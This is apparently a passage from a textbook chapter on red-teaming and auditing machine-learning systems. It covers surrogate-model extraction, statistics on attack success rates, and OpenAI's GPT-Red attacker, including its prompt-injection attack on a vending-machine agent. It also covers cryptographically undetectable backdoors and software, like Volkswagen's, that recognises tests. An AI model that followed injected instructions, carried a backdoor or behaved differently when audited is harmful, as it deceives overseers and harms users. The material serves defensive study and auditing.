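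When setting the scope, planners have to decide whether the team will test the model alone or the whole system around it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam. A post has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and suspicious activity before it reaches a content classifier. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which check was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. A team that tests only the classifier could therefore report successful attacks that the earlier checks would have blocked. It could also miss attacks in which the model makes no mistake. In one study the paper cites, preprocessing turned the attacker's picture into a different one, which the model labelled correctly.

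The goal needs a test that two people would apply in the same way. "Get the advertisement, with a working link, into the inbox of a test account" meets this requirement, while "find weaknesses in the filter" is too vague. The attacker the team is imitating determines its access and budget. The spammer in the earlier threat model, for example, sees only whether a message arrived and has 500 attempts. An owner may give the team more access to save time, as long as the report includes this. The budget should also limit days and money, because an expert who spends a month on 500 queries is a different attacker from a script that sends them in an hour.

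### From reconnaissance to the live target

During reconnaissance, the team finds out what kind of model the target uses, what data it was probably trained on and what it returns. Pearce and Severi, in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommend reading product documentation, patents and research papers. They say a bare label helps an attacker, a label with a score helps more, and a score for every class helps most. Pearce had already copied Proofpoint's spam engine, and by then led a red team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

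This stage can end an exercise early. If the team finds the weights in an unprotected folder, it has little reason to use hundreds of queries to build an approximate copy, and it should tell the owner about the folder the same day.

Otherwise the team builds a surrogate, a local copy of the target model. Pearce and Severi call a local copy "the most fundamental attack primitive" and recommend making one "all the time". The team can attack the copy as often as it likes without using up queries to the target or alerting anyone. It trains the surrogate on most of the target's answers and keeps the rest to measure how closely the surrogate matches the target.

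The team then looks for inputs that fool the surrogate and sends the best ones to the target, where some will fail. Pearce and Severi warn that saving an altered picture as a JPEG can ruin the attack, because compression changes the pixels again. An input that has fooled only the surrogate therefore doesn't yet count as a finding. The team logs every attempt on the target, including failures. It may continue after the first success, because one success shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works.

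### Evidence, report and retest

For each finding, the owner needs the exact input and output, the time, and the model's version and settings. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team should repeat the attempt and report how many of the repeats worked.

Someone also has to check that each success is real. If the team has removed so much from an advertisement that nobody would buy anything, delivering it doesn't count as a success. Automatic grading also makes mistakes. When OpenAI replayed human-written attacks against its model GPT-5.6, the automatic grader recorded one success, but a person who reviewed it found that the attack had failed.

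When a weakness can't be fully repaired, Sinha and colleagues advise teams to report it as a class, and to report each working example as a separate vulnerability within that class. Blocking the team's 14 successful messages would deal with those examples but not the underlying weakness, because a spammer could write another message that works. The owner may get further by changing something outside the model, such as how many attempts each account can make.

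A retest should replay the old attacks to confirm the repair, then let the team attack again with knowledge of the repair. KataGo's first repair, for example, stopped the original adversary but not the same adversary after further training. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) also recommends that a team try newly learned techniques on systems it has already tested.

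### Fourteen successes in 200 attempts

Suppose a team tests a full-sized spam filter under the spammer's threat model. It uses 300 of its 500 queries for extraction and 200 for evasion. For evasion, it makes ten attempts with each of 20 advertisements, so that the result doesn't depend on one text. The filter delivers 14 of the 200 messages.

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, here 14/200 or 7%. With so few successes, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, for a measured rate p and n attempts is

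( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.07 and n = 200, it runs from about 4.2% to 11.4%.

A rate of 7% may sound reassuring, but the spammer can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For 50 attempts this is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. At the lower end of the interval it is still 88%.

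However, the attempts are probably not independent, because some advertisements may be much easier to disguise than others. Suppose that all 14 successes came from two of the 20 advertisements, seven from each. If the attempts were independent, about half the advertisements should have got through at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%), so two out of 20 would be strong evidence that they are not. A new advertisement might then have about a 10% chance of being one that can get past the filter, and if it isn't, 50 attempts may all fail.

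Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to attack another model with the same number of queries: making each attempt separately, or seeing the result of each attempt before making the next. The attacker that saw its results succeeded more often, especially with many queries. The target may also change between attempts, for instance by blocking an account after 30 suspicious messages, which would make later attempts worthless.

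"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or, as Wallace and colleagues define it in that experiment, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. By their definition, the example's rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. If the 14 successes had come from 14 different advertisements, it would have been 70%, though the rate per attempt would still have been 7%. A rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is given with it.

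The other measures of the same imaginary exercise might look like this:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per success | All queries, including those for extraction, divided by successes | 500/14, about 36 |
| Surrogate fidelity at a given budget | Agreement with the target on messages not used in training | 44 of 50 (88%) after 250 training queries |
| Cost per success | Wages, computing and query charges, divided by successes | $8,000/14, about $570 |
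| Time to detection | Time from the first query to the first alert that somebody acts on | Day 4 of 5, after 420 queries |

The fidelity is less impressive than it looks. With only 50 test messages, the interval runs from 76% to 94%, and if the filter delivers 80% of such messages, a surrogate that passed everything would also score 80%. The team spent $570 per delivered message but $4,000 for each of the two advertisements that got through, so the cost depends on which of these the owner counts. If nobody had noticed the team, the time to detection would be "more than five days", which is a finding about the operator's staff as much as about the filter.

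Queries per success can be a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get each one past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone and had finished by day 12. The fourth team automated its thousands of queries, which probably took little human effort. The winning attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most skilled work, although the winners spent some of the 42 days waiting to see what others would do.

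### Early exercises at Microsoft, MITRE and Google

MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems drawn from real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research. In one early case, Microsoft's Azure red team and machine-learning specialists ran an exercise to disrupt an internal service. According to the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, the team used a valid account to find the model file and training data. It searched for adversarial examples offline, then sent them to the live service and achieved its goal. AVID lists the exercise under software vulnerabilities and information leaks as well as adversarial examples.

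The team did not need to extract a surrogate because it had the model. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Hyrum Anderson, who worked in the group at the time, drew a similar lesson from what was probably the same exercise. He concluded that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning. He also found that, outside security products, few people knew about weaknesses in models and almost nobody defended against them.

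Another Microsoft exercise targeted a product that runs AI models on local devices. Access control would have helped less here, because the team could study a publicly available version of the product's model without breaking in. The team used an automated search to alter a picture in ways that people could not see, and the product misclassified it.

MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team used an account on the service to list the people it could recognise. It had no access to the model, so it trained a stand-in on public data and used that to design a physical patch. The patch made the service give the specific wrong identification the team wanted. In another case, academic researchers used the output of commercial translation services to build copies that translated nearly as well. Inputs designed on the copies made Google Translate and Systran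 change chosen words or drop sentences.

The catalogue gives no query counts or success rates for these four cases. Contributors are asked for attacks that exploited a weakness in a commercial system, so failed exercises are unlikely to appear. The cases show that attacks developed on a substitute model can work against live products, but not how often they do.

Google's 2023 report by Fabian and Crisp is mainly useful as a record of how a large company organised the work. They trace the term "red team" to American war games of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Google used "red teaming" to mean simulating a whole attack by someone with a specific goal, and "adversarial testing" to mean probing single parts of a system, such as by searching for prompts that produce bad answers. It expected engineers to do adversarial testing themselves.

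Fabian and Crisp wanted exercises to improve detection and give defenders practice, so time to detection should be one of the measures. They reported that conventional controls reduced the risk of many attacks, but that some findings had no simple fix. Most attacks in their report are invented scenarios, such as a company collecting answers from a competitor's model to train its own, so outsiders cannot tell how Google's products performed.

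### GPT-Red

Human red teams are slow and expensive, and developers of language models need far more attacks for training than people can write. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other language models. GPT-Red mainly attempts prompt injection, along with some jailbreaks, but does not attempt extraction.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red through self-play against several defending models at once. GPT-Red was rewarded when its attack worked, and a defender was rewarded when it both resisted the attack and finished the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have done well by refusing everything. GPT-Red's predecessors tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when trained against only one defender. Training against several forced the attacker to look for each one's weakness. The training took about as much computing power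 as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

Under the threat model, the attacker, GPT-Red, could change either one result that the defender received from a tool, such as a web page or an email, or a few unimportant files. It usually received the user's latest message and could query the defender a limited number of times. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules. In some respects, GPT-Red had more information than most outside attackers would. It sometimes received a record of everything the defender did after an attack, and often the probabilities that the defender had assigned to its words.

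OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The paper compares average success rates, so the human figure may reflect typical attacks rather than the red-teamers' combined results. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

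Two other tests came closer to ordinary red-team work. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding assistant, GPT-Red and an untrained attacker, GPT-5.5, did about equally well at first, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

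OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of the competition, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. In tests of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. The competition test left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should do worse. But an attacker with a 4% chance of success per attempt would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

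A greater worry is that GPT-Red helped to train the model it was testing. The Go programs that had learned to beat known adversaries still lost to new ones. OpenAI's result would be more convincing if an attacker with no part in the training had done about as badly as GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, which is some evidence of this kind, but people wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to the new one.

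### How strong should the attacker be?

Many practitioners think that researchers test against attackers who hardly exist. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying in July 2022. They went through 4,600 pages to collect 100 possible examples, and found mostly simple tricks that required no gradient: 25 pages had altered the style of a company's name, 23 had blurred a logo and 20 had cropped something. By contrast, among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 89% considered only neural networks and just 20% experimented on real systems.

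The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. Still, attackers who can evade the detector by blurring a logo have little reason to try anything harder.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that generous assumptions about attackers have held back useful defences. One of their examples is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has full access to the detection model. Even with partial knowledge of the hospital's records, the attacker has to know of about 24,700 accesses in a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would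 know of 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector entirely.

Eykholt and colleagues also object that most published attacks start with the exploit and skip reconnaissance, the stage when a defender might notice the attacker. Researchers then expect a defence to be nearly perfect and part of the model itself. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate on attacked inputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) supports this complaint from inside industry, drawing on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It concludes that such defences had not made those systems much safer, because the assumptions behind them often failed in practice.

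The case for testing against the strongest attacker is that weaker tests have often misled people, as they did with gradient masking and with the language-model defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke. Secrets about a model can also leak, and if its weights are published, attackers already have them. Attack expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. In 2022, a skilled attack meant hiring a skilled person, but a trained attacker model such as GPT-Red can be copied and run many times.

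A success by a weak attacker is alarming because many people could repeat it, whereas a success by an attacker with the weights and unlimited queries may never matter in practice. Failure is more informative when the attacker is strong, because if an attacker with every advantage fails, weaker ones probably will too. A weak attacker's failure is little evidence that stronger ones would fail. An owner with a small budget should therefore probably start with cheap, realistic attacks and move on to stronger ones only when those fail.

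### When the team finds nothing

If all 200 attempts on the spam filter had failed, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a spammer with 500 independent attempts would almost certainly get through. The calculation also assumes that the spammer is no better than the team and uses no method the team overlooked.

More time might also have changed the result. In the phishing contest, nobody seems to have evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages before day 12, but four teams had done it by day 42. If the organisers had stopped after ten days, they might have concluded that no team could do it. A result also applies only to the version the team tested, and an update to the model, its threshold or the surrounding software can bring back an old weakness.

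A failed exercise can still be informative if there is good reason to think the team would have found a weakness had one existed. One way to check is to give the same team, with the same tools and budget, an older or deliberately weakened version of the system. If the team fails there too, its first failure is stronger evidence of the team's limits than of the model's security. GPT-Red passes this check because it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, so poor attacking alone is unlikely to explain its low success rate against GPT-5.6.

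Even a very good team looks only for what its imagined attacker wants. If the filter blocks a tenth of legitimate letters in Portuguese, a team that spends 500 queries trying to deliver advertisements will probably never find out.

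## What an output audit adds to a code review

Suppose the toy filter's list of private words contains only English ones. A friendly 50-word letter in English, with two private words and one link, has the measurements (0, 4, 2), scores −2 and reaches the inbox. The same letter in Portuguese has the measurements (0, 0, 2), scores 2 and goes to spam. A code reviewer may notice that the list is in English, but only an audit of the filter's outputs can show how many Portuguese letters it blocks.

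### Planning the audit

To audit a model's outputs before release, an auditor states the criteria, chooses inputs, sends them to the model, judges the answers and reports how uncertain the result is. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, write a criterion as a function g that assigns a number to any model f. The model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If the filter may flag no more than one in a hundred legitimate messages in any language, then

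g(f) = (highest share of legitimate messages flagged in any language) − 0.01

The auditor has to decide which languages to include, where to get the messages and who will judge whether each one is legitimate. These people should label the messages before they see the spam filter's verdicts, because a verdict of "spam" can influence how someone reads a borderline message. The auditor should query the complete system that customers will use, with its final threshold, and record the version.

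The result can depend on what the auditor presumes. Suppose the filter flags 3 of 200 legitimate Portuguese letters, or 1.5%. If the auditor presumes that the filter complies with the 1% limit, it passes, because a filter with a true rate of exactly 1% would flag three or more letters about a third of the time. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the owner has to show that the rate is below 1%, and the filter fails on the same evidence. Even 200 letters with none flagged wouldn't be enough at the usual 5% significance level, which would take 299. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law, and note that a presumption of compliance gives the owner no incentive to provide evidence.

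### Four kinds of test

An auditor can estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use by randomly sampling messages like those the filter will receive and measuring the share it gets wrong. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the sample represents that mail. Messages from an English-speaking office, for example, would reveal little about how often the filter fails on Portuguese ones.

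Comparing groups can reveal differences that an average conceals. Cen and Alur describe one measure, statistical parity, which limits the gap between the shares of two groups that a model selects. It would be a poor criterion for a spam filter, because if 60% of Portuguese mail and 30% of English mail were spam, a perfect filter would flag twice the share of Portuguese mail. Comparing errors on legitimate messages makes more sense, though someone then has to label the messages. If the filter flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate English messages and 100 of 1,000 Portuguese ones, the gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 11.

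Other tests check that irrelevant changes don't affect the answer. The auditor might replace the name at the end of each letter and see whether the verdict changes. A model can fail even this simple test. If "price" is on the list of sales words, changing the writer's name to Price moves the English letter above from (0, 4, 2) to (2, 4, 2) and raises its score from −2 to 2.

Cen and Alur give a general version of this test, in which similar inputs must receive similar outputs:

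D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different two inputs are, D measures how different their outputs are, and L is the strictest limit the auditor wants to enforce. The toy filter's score satisfies this with L = 6 if d is the largest change in any one measurement. The filter's decisions can't satisfy it for any L, because two messages on either side of the threshold can be as similar as you like and still get opposite verdicts. To test decisions, the auditor therefore has to pick particular input changes that shouldn't affect the verdict.

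Adversarial search uses red-team methods to look for the permitted input that causes the most harm. It tests whether the model stays within a set limit on the harm any permitted input can cause. A single input that exceeds the limit proves that the model breaks it, but the model may still break it even if the search finds no such input.

### Three thousand answers without a failure

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 messages at random and the filter handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

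p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If an audit finds no failures in n queries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 queries, the bound is 0.1%, so a filter that handles 10 million messages could get anywhere from zero to about 10,000 of them wrong. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the auditor would need about 30,000 queries without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

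The calculation assumes that the judges notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the messages are in Portuguese, the sample contains only 60 of them, and 60 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9%. An auditor who cares about a small group should sample it separately.

The bound does not cover inputs that an attacker selects. A spammer's carefully reworded advertisement may be so unusual that it would never turn up in 3,000 messages, or even 3 billion, but once the spammer has found it, every copy gets through.

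### Choosing the next query from the last answer

Random sampling is wasteful if people have to judge every answer. Auditors often test 10 to 50 cases, look at the failures, and choose further cases that resemble them. This finds problems quickly, but it invalidates ordinary statistics. An auditor who recalculates a standard p-value after every answer, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will eventually report a fault even if the model is sound.

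Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way to draw valid conclusions from such audits. They treat the audit as a series of bets. With each answer, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that the model reaches a certain accuracy q in every group that makes up at least a given share of its inputs.

For example, let q be 80%, and suppose the auditor suspects that the filter is right about Portuguese mail only half the time. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the filter really is right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

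0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1

so the auditor cannot expect to make money. With a higher accuracy, the auditor should expect to lose. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. The limit holds however the auditor picks the next group to test and whenever the auditor stops, and this is what "anytime-valid" means. Six wrong answers among the first ten would turn 1 unit into 2.5⁶ × 0.625⁴, or about 37. The auditor could stop there and report a failing group, with at most a 5% chance of such a finding if the filter were sound.

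Passing a model takes longer. The auditor tests the hypothesis that their own method will find a failing group within m queries, and passes the model if the evidence contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can pass a model before query m with a probability higher than its permitted error rate, so the auditor has to use all m queries first. A larger m makes the audit stricter.

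The researchers tried the method on a system that used a language model to extract facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had checked its answers on 81 notes in 28 categories. Its answers matched theirs 88% of the time, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With q set at 83%, an automated auditor given only the text of the queries learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In the best cases across their experiments, the researchers needed only about 20 observations to reach a conclusion.

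How convincing a pass is depends on how well the auditor searched. In simulations with science questions, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a known weakness. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies a model in general only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. In the experiments, a group also had to make up at least 5% of inputs to count, which would be half a million messages for a filter that handles 10 million. The method is therefore well suited to finding a language that the filter handles badly, but not to finding the one message that a spammer needs.

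### Which inspection finds which fault

| Fault | Code review | Output audit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file, which runs hidden commands when a program loads it | Yes, if reviewers check the file and the loading code | No, since the answers may be normal |
| Exposed score | Yes | Yes, if auditors examine the whole response, including hidden headers |
| Missing rate limit | Yes, in the configuration | Only if auditors send many queries quickly |
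| Mismatched preprocessing | Finds the cause | Finds the effect |
| Brittle decision boundary | No | Yes, by adversarial search |
| Unequal error rates | Rarely | Yes, by comparing groups |
| Software that recognises a test | Yes, if the condition is in readable code | Only under realistic conditions |
| Different model served after the audit | Yes, if reviewers can inspect the live system | Sometimes, by repeating queries |

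Some faults, such as mismatched preprocessing, need both a code review and an output audit. Suppose the training code correctly counts links per hundred words, but the serving code forgets to divide by the length of the message. A 600-word letter with six private words and two links should have the measurements (0, 1, 1/3) and a score of −4. The serving code instead computes (0, 1, 2), which gives a score of 1, and the filter flags the letter. A reviewer who reads either program alone will see a reasonable way to count links, and tests on 100-word messages will pass. An auditor who samples longer letters will notice that the filter blocks too many, but may blame the weights and recommend retraining, which would waste money because the new weights would go into the same faulty program. The auditor's result does, however, give the reviewer a reason to compare the two programs.

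An exposed score is easier to catch, but an auditor who reads only the verdicts will miss it, as most recipients of mail filtered by Proofpoint would have. For the last two faults in the table, both reviewers and auditors have to consider that someone may be trying to deceive them.

### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should get more than the ability to send queries. It calls for white-box access to the weights and "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. A code review depends on outside-the-box access. The paper criticises Google for claiming, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code,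 such as checking inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues mainly object that an AI system has too many possible inputs for queries to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and are likely to miss jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and backdoors. With access to the weights, auditors can use gradients to find weak points, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Casper and colleagues also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed as white-box attacks on open models.

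They also give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for flattery. An auditor with the weights could test whether the model's internal state registers whether a user is conservative or liberal. If it does not, this kind of flattery is unlikely in any conversation. They admit that methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

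Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, defended them against Casper and colleagues in a blog post, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. Casper and colleagues had objected that queries do not show which component failed or how to repair it. O'Neil replied that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find and fix the cause. She argued that an auditor who was paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems. If a system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination, she does not care how it reasons.

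Her reply is convincing for the audits she describes. If a hospital's software treated Black patients worse than others, an auditor can prove it from past decisions without the weights. But a model has no such record before release, and historical data can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. So Casper and colleagues have the better argument about evasion. They also point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, and O'Neil does not answer this. Even the 0.1% bound assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample.

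D'Amour and colleagues found that the same data and code can produce different models. Cen and Alur therefore argue that auditors can determine whether a model meets a criterion only if they have access to the finished model. They compare a black-box audit to a crash test, which does not require the tester to understand every part of the car. Such an audit can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so Cen and Alur recommend carefully chosen additional access for those questions.

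Either kind of access puts the owner's model at risk of being copied. Cen and Alur warn that enough audit queries would let someone reconstruct the model, and suggest that limiting queries may be appropriate. Four queries would be enough to reconstruct the toy filter. White-box access makes copying trivial unless the owner takes precautions. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or inviting them to work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

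### Backdoors that defeat both inspections

Full access has limits too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, it can slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

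One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. It treats one part of each application as a text and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the answer. Otherwise, the original model does.

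Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single application on which the altered model and the original differ. Random sampling, group comparisons and even adversarial search will therefore miss the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption most of modern cryptography shares. Somebody who inspects the model may still notice the signature check, because this construction does not disguise it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that certain signature checks can be written as a small neural network, so a reviewer would see weights rather than a suspicious line of code.

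Another kind of backdoor can't be detected by inspecting the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company runs the agreed program on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input then reverses the model's answer. An inspector could tell the two sets of numbers apart only by solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. For a second kind of network, the proof instead assumes that a problem called planted clique is hard.

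A reviewer could confirm that every line of the training code was correct and still accept a model with a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the reviewer can find out where those numbers came from or supply them. Randomised smoothing can also disable a backdoor if the owner knows roughly the size of the secret input changes that trigger it, but an attacker who knows about the added noise can plan for it.

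These proofs show that such backdoors are possible, but not how common they are. The networks in the stronger result are far simpler than those in commercial use, where training normally changes all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern could survive such training.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is also in a weaker position than the company in the example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples cannot keep its trigger rule cryptographically secret from a defender who has the weights. This is because, if a model can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights,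 no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known case of software built to cheat on a test comes from the car industry. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The main American sequence lasted 1,877 seconds and covered 11.04 miles. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

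The laboratory test was an output audit in which the manufacturer knew every input in advance. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes a different one, for which the International Council on Clean Transportation hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment on Californian roads. The researchers drove one of the cars almost 4,000 kilometres and also tested two of the three in a state laboratory. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

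These figures showed a gap but not its cause. The team ran the tests in the spring of 2013 and completed its final report in May 2014, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a team member. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device only on 3 September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they did so after regulators demanded an explanation, and disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

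Code analysis then supplied the details. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined the engine control unit's software and found that it recognised a test by conditions including time and distance travelled. They wrote a program to search other versions of the software for the same defeat device, and found a potential one in 406 of 926 versions. Road tests on that scale would have been extremely expensive. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in a Fiat model. The supplier, Bosch, appeared to have written the code for both companies, while the carmakers set the numbers that controlled what it did. A review of the code without those numbers would have been incomplete.

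For both companies, suspicious measurements on the road came before the published analysis of the code. Contag and colleagues knew roughly what to look for, and their automatic search targeted a device they had already found by hand. A reviewer with no such suspicion would have faced a very large program full of legitimate conditions. The case therefore supports inspecting both code and outputs, and is mainly evidence against predictable tests. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

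The Volkswagen case also contradicts Cen and Alur's claim that, although people may behave differently when audited, a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. That is true only if the system can't tell an audit from ordinary use, or its makers haven't made it respond differently to the two. A condition that detects the test could be harder to find in a learned model than in Volkswagen's code, because it might be somewhere in the weights, where Contag and colleagues' methods for reading code would not find it.

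### Is the audited model the one being served?

An honest audit of a trustworthy model can still mislead customers if the provider later serves them a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this problem for language models accessed over the internet, where a provider may advertise one model but answer with another, such as a smaller model from the same family, intentionally or by mistake.

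A reviewer with access to the provider's servers can directly check whether the model's weights have changed since the audit. During the audit, the reviewer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and can later compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. A match doesn't prove that this file answers every request, so the reviewer also has to look at how the provider distributes requests among its models.

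An outside auditor can only repeat queries and compare the answers. Suppose that after an audit, the operator of a spam filter starts sending 10% of messages to a cheaper filter, which disagrees with the original on 5% of messages. An auditor who resubmits messages from the original audit will see a changed verdict on only 0.5% of them. With 200 messages, the auditor has a 37% chance of seeing no change (0.995²⁰⁰).

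Language models make this harder, because most of them can give different answers to the same question. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that partial substitution can't be seen in any single response. Honest providers also differ in legitimate ways, such as in temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is. Its method can tell the two apart because an honest change of settings makes the whole batch of answers more or less probable under the claimed model, while a substitute produces some individual answers that would be unusual for that model at any temperature. The researchers checked 26 honest services that ran two open models, along with six substitute models, and collected 143,955 responses. An auditor using this method needs the probabilities that the claimed model would assign to each answer, which are easy to compute for an open model but often unavailable for a closed one.

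*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on outputs or writing style often have limited robustness against realistic model substitutions by a provider. A provider that recognised an auditor's account could also serve the genuine model only to that account, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Auditors should therefore repeat their queries from ordinary customer accounts, at irregular times and with new wording.

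## Monitoring live queries and answers for extraction

An audit before release can show how much a model's answers give away, but the provider has to monitor real queries and answers as they arrive to find out whether anyone is collecting them to extract the model. Someone extracting a model tries to look like any other customer, as does an auditor who queries it from ordinary accounts, but the extractor has far more queries to hide.

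### Why a single query looks ordinary

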